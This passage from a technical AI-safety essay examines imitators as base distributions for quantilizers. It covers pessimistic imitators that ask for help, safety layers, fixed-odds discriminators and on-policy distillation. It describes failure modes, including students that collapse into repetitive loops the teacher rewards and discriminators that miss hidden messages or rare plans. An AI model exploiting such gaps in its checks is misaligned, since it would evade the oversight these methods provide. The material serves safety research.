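| Base probability | Agent with a limit of 10 nats | 0.01-quantilizer |
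|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁵, or 3.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 2⁻¹⁰, or 0.1% | 100% | 9.8% |
| 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million | 76% | 0.0095% |
| 2⁻³⁰, or one in a billion | 51% | 0.0000093% |

If Mixtral falls silent in one conversation out of 22,000, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so in at most one out of 220. Limiting the total variation distance from the base would be worse than limiting the KL divergence. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that an agent under a total variation limit makes only utility-maximizing actions more likely, even if its base imitates the person perfectly.

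But the quantilizer limits a plan's probability only relative to the clone's. By the theorem, the predictor gives utility-seeking plans a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), so if those plans rank highest, a quantilizer chooses them with a probability of at least 2^(−Δ)/q, capped at 1. With q = 0.01, this minimum matters most if Δ is below about 7 bits, because the quantilizer then always chooses such plans. In practice, describing a new event and a utility function would normally take many more bits, which is reassuring because it makes the minimum much lower.

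Repeated use weakens this protection, as it does when an agent quantilizes one step at a time. A system that faces ten kinds of unprecedented event, each with the 9.8% risk in the table, has a 64% chance of choosing a bad plan at least once.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues recommend replacing the predictor with a pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). It also weighs many models of the demonstrator, but it gives each action the lowest probability that any of the top models assigns, instead of averaging the models. To find the top models, it ranks all of them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all models ranked above it. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

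Suppose two top models predict which way a driver will turn at a junction. One assigns a 70% probability to left and 30% to right, and the other assigns 50% to each. The imitator turns left with 50% probability, turns right with 30%, and asks with 20%.

If the true model is among the top ones, the lowest probability is never above the human probability. The same is then true of every complete plan that the imitator produces without help, so its density ratio is at most 1. A quantilizer that uses this imitator as its base satisfies:

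Q(x) ≤ m(x)/q ≤ h(x)/q

This is the original guarantee with real people's behavior as the base distribution. It requires the quantilizer to keep "ask for help" as a possible outcome. If half the sampled plans end in a question and the developers discard those, each remaining plan becomes twice as likely, which doubles the ceiling.

The guarantee can also fail if the true model drops out of the top set. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability that this ever happens is at most α/w, where w is the weight the imitator initially gives to the true model. With w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the bound is 1%. Lowering it to 0.01% requires α = 0.00001, which makes the imitator more cautious, so it asks questions more often.

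They also prove that the asking probability falls over time. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, and the demonstrator has |A| possible actions, then:

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A|·α⁻³·(24/w + 12)

The right-hand side is finite, so the questions become rarer, but it is far too large to be a useful estimate of their number. In a toy simulation, the imitator learned to recommend restaurants to a travel agency's demanding clients. It started with about half a million models of the human agent and asked for help in an average of about 490 of 32,768 steps. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

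The guarantee relative to human behavior weakens slightly when a person answers the imitator's questions during a plan. An action's total probability can then be up to 1 + θ times its human probability, because the person may choose it after the imitator asks. If θ is 1.5% at every step, a 100-step plan can be at most 4.4 times as likely as it would be among people. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give a more general bound for events that are rare under the demonstrator, which doesn't require an estimate of θ. But it shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of the event's rarity. With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, it doesn't limit the probability of an event in a single step unless the human probability is below about 10⁻³⁴⁵⁶.

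Nobody can run the exact algorithm on a realistic set of models. It also assumes that the true demonstrator is among the models and that developers can estimate w, but Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general method for estimating it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might approximate the top set, but they hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might make the same mistake.

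Pessimism also reduces usefulness. At one point in the restaurant simulation, the top models' probabilities for the same recommendation ranged from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used 0.11. If the models disagree this much at many steps, the rare plans that solve hard tasks may have almost no probability in the base distribution, and the quantilizer will mostly ask for help.

### A safety layer on adversarial imitation

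Developers who lack enough recordings for cloning can instead restrict what an adversarial imitator can do. Geiger and Straehle's driving imitator, which never crashed in their tests, replaces each unsafe action with a nearby safe one before the car carries it out. Geiger and Straehle also asked whether developers must include this safety layer during training or can add it afterward.

If the layer was present during training, their bound for occupancy measures applies, so the error in expected total cost grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. If developers add the layer only afterward, the error can grow with the square of the number of steps until it reaches its maximum.

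The extra error arises because the layer takes the imitator into situations it never encountered in training. In the paper's example, an imitator occasionally drifts too close to the car in front but has learned to recover. A layer added after training blocks that recovery and sends the car onto the side strip, where the imitator hasn't learned what to do and stays forever. These are worst-case results, and they assume that the demonstrator always drives safely. On real highway data, training with the layer reduced the final position error by less than 5% compared with adding it afterward.

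The layer removes listed disasters from the quantilizer's base distribution entirely, so the quantilizer can't select them however strongly it optimizes. It also moves their probability onto the nearest safe actions. Emergency stops, for example, may then be much more common than they are among people, and they could cause harm that the layer doesn't check for.

### A discriminator that bets at fixed odds

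Christiano has suggested a discriminator that bets at fixed odds instead of estimating probabilities. For each plan, the discriminator may bet that the imitator produced it, winning 1 if it is right and losing K if the plan came from a person. If both sources are equally common, a perfect bettor's expected winnings are proportional to:

B = Σ max(0, m(x) − K·h(x))

B is zero exactly when no plan is more than K times as likely under the imitator as among people. Training the imitator to leave the bettor without a profit therefore aims for the density-ratio cap that a quantilizer needs. With K = 1, B is the total variation distance, which penalizes every difference between the two distributions.

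At the junction described earlier, people turn left 70% of the time, right 30% of the time, and never drive across the grass. With K = 2, the bettor can't profit from an imitator that always turns left, because its density ratio is 1.43, which is below K. If the imitator crosses the grass once in 1,000 trips, the bettor makes a profit of 0.001 by betting on those trips alone. Training would therefore correct the dangerous grass crossings but not the harmless excess of left turns.

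If the bettor still makes a profit and no plan costs more than C, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most (K·E_h[c] + B·C)/q. If a disaster has a cost of 1 and a human would cause it with a probability of one in a million, then with K = 2, B = 0.00001 and q = 0.01 the bound is 0.12%.

Christiano proposed the game as a way to train the quantilizer itself. Training a system to maximize utility without letting the bettor profit, with K set to 1/q, produces a quantilizer that doesn't have to draw and score 1/q plans for every decision. The game changes the training objective, but a real bettor misses the same things as an ordinary discriminator, including hidden messages and plans too rare to appear in the recordings.

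### On-policy distillation

If a trusted model of human behavior already exists, developers can train a smaller imitator on a reward without having to learn that reward. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an AI company's guide to the method, uses the reward:

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

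AIRL's reward has the same form, but AIRL has to learn the first term, while here the teacher supplies it. Training therefore has a known target and no discriminator to fool. Each token is rewarded only for its own score, so the student gets no credit for steering toward situations with higher rewards later. Thinking Machines calls this kind of reward "unhackable", because a low divergence always means behavior that is likely under the teacher. The method also needs less computing time than ordinary reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 developers reported that it reached 74.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with ten times as much computing time.

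A known target does not guarantee that training reaches it. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, compared successful runs with one that collapsed, in which a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student:

| | Answers cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2.1% | 0% | 19.6% |
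| Student before training | 4.1% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Student after training | 99.4% | 38.0% | 5.4% |

The teacher almost never repeated itself, but it gave its best scores to the student's long and repetitive answers. The likely reason, described in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), is that once a text has fallen into a loop, the teacher also predicts that the loop will continue, so its scores don't correct the student.

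Suppose entering a loop adds 10 nats to the student's divergence from the teacher and continuing it adds nothing, while ordinary text adds 0.1 nats per token because the student can't match the teacher exactly. Over 8,000 tokens, the loop adds 10 nats and the ordinary answer adds 800, so the student that never leaves the loop is closer to the teacher by the measure used in training. Mixtral's silence worked the same way, adding to the divergence only once, at the start. A student with a divergence near zero would behave like its teacher, but the collapsed student's divergence never got that low.

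Cui, Yan and colleagues reduced the collapse by excluding answers that hit the length limit, which raised average accuracy by 3.08 percentage points. Cloning the teacher before starting on-policy training also helped, because the student then produced fewer bad answers to reinforce. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation works only if the teacher and student have compatible ways of reasoning.

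Even successful runs may remove plans that a quantilizer needs. Average accuracy in one such run rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. But given hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original student could solve 73 problems, compared with 65 and 63 for the trained students in two successful settings. Training had made the usual solutions more common without adding new ones. A quantilizer already searches for rare successes, so it would gain less from this training than an ordinary user would.

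*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies a related statistical disadvantage. A teacher's own answers reveal what it prefers, but scores for the student's answers may never reveal a preference for something the student doesn't try. In a toy experiment in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), the reward became an unstable training signal when the teacher spread its probability over many options, as a model of human behavior often should. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison in which reverse KL gave better average accuracy than forward KL, but also produced less varied and much longer answers in one setting.

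The main limitation for a base distribution is that people can't supply exact probabilities for each token, so the teacher has to be a model, usually a clone. The student can then inherit the clone's tendency toward simple, inhuman behavior in new situations.

### Choosing an imitator and checking it

The choice depends mostly on the available data and on whether people can help after deployment:

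| Conditions | Most suitable imitator | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Many recordings of text or other discrete choices | Behavioral clone with access to the full history | Inhuman plans in new situations |
| Few recordings, continuous movement and a good simulator | Adversarial imitator trained with a safety layer | Harms that the layer does not check |
| People available to answer questions | Approximation of the pessimistic imitator | Mistakes shared by all its models |
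| A trusted imitator that is too expensive to run | Cloned copy, then on-policy distillation if needed | The teacher's errors and lost variety |

For most proposed quantilizers, which would plan in text, the first row is the natural starting point. A clone also lets developers calculate the exact probability it gives to any written plan. They can write out plans that no sensible person would follow, such as staying silent, repeating one step forever or handing the task to a maximizer, and add up the probabilities of the different versions. If the total is above one in 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer could choose such a plan more than 1% of the time. Finding the same problem by random sampling would take tens of thousands of plans.

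Developers could test how an imitator behaves in new situations by removing an entire type of situation from the training data, such as every recording that involves a power failure, and then comparing the imitator with people in that situation. Tests on ordinary held-out recordings can't show this. Developers could also train several clones on different parts of the data and measure how much their probabilities for the same plan differ. Large differences would show where a pessimistic imitator would ask for help.

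Developers can audit an imitator by training a new discriminator to bet at fixed odds on one set of human and imitator plans, then counting its winnings on another set. Reliable winnings at odds of K = 2 would show that the imitator produces some plans more than twice as often as people do, though a failure to win might only mean that the discriminator was weak. The most informative test uses plans the quantilizer would select under several different utility functions, alongside human plans selected in the same way. If the imitator matches people, the two sets should be as hard to tell apart after selection by the same utility function as they were before.
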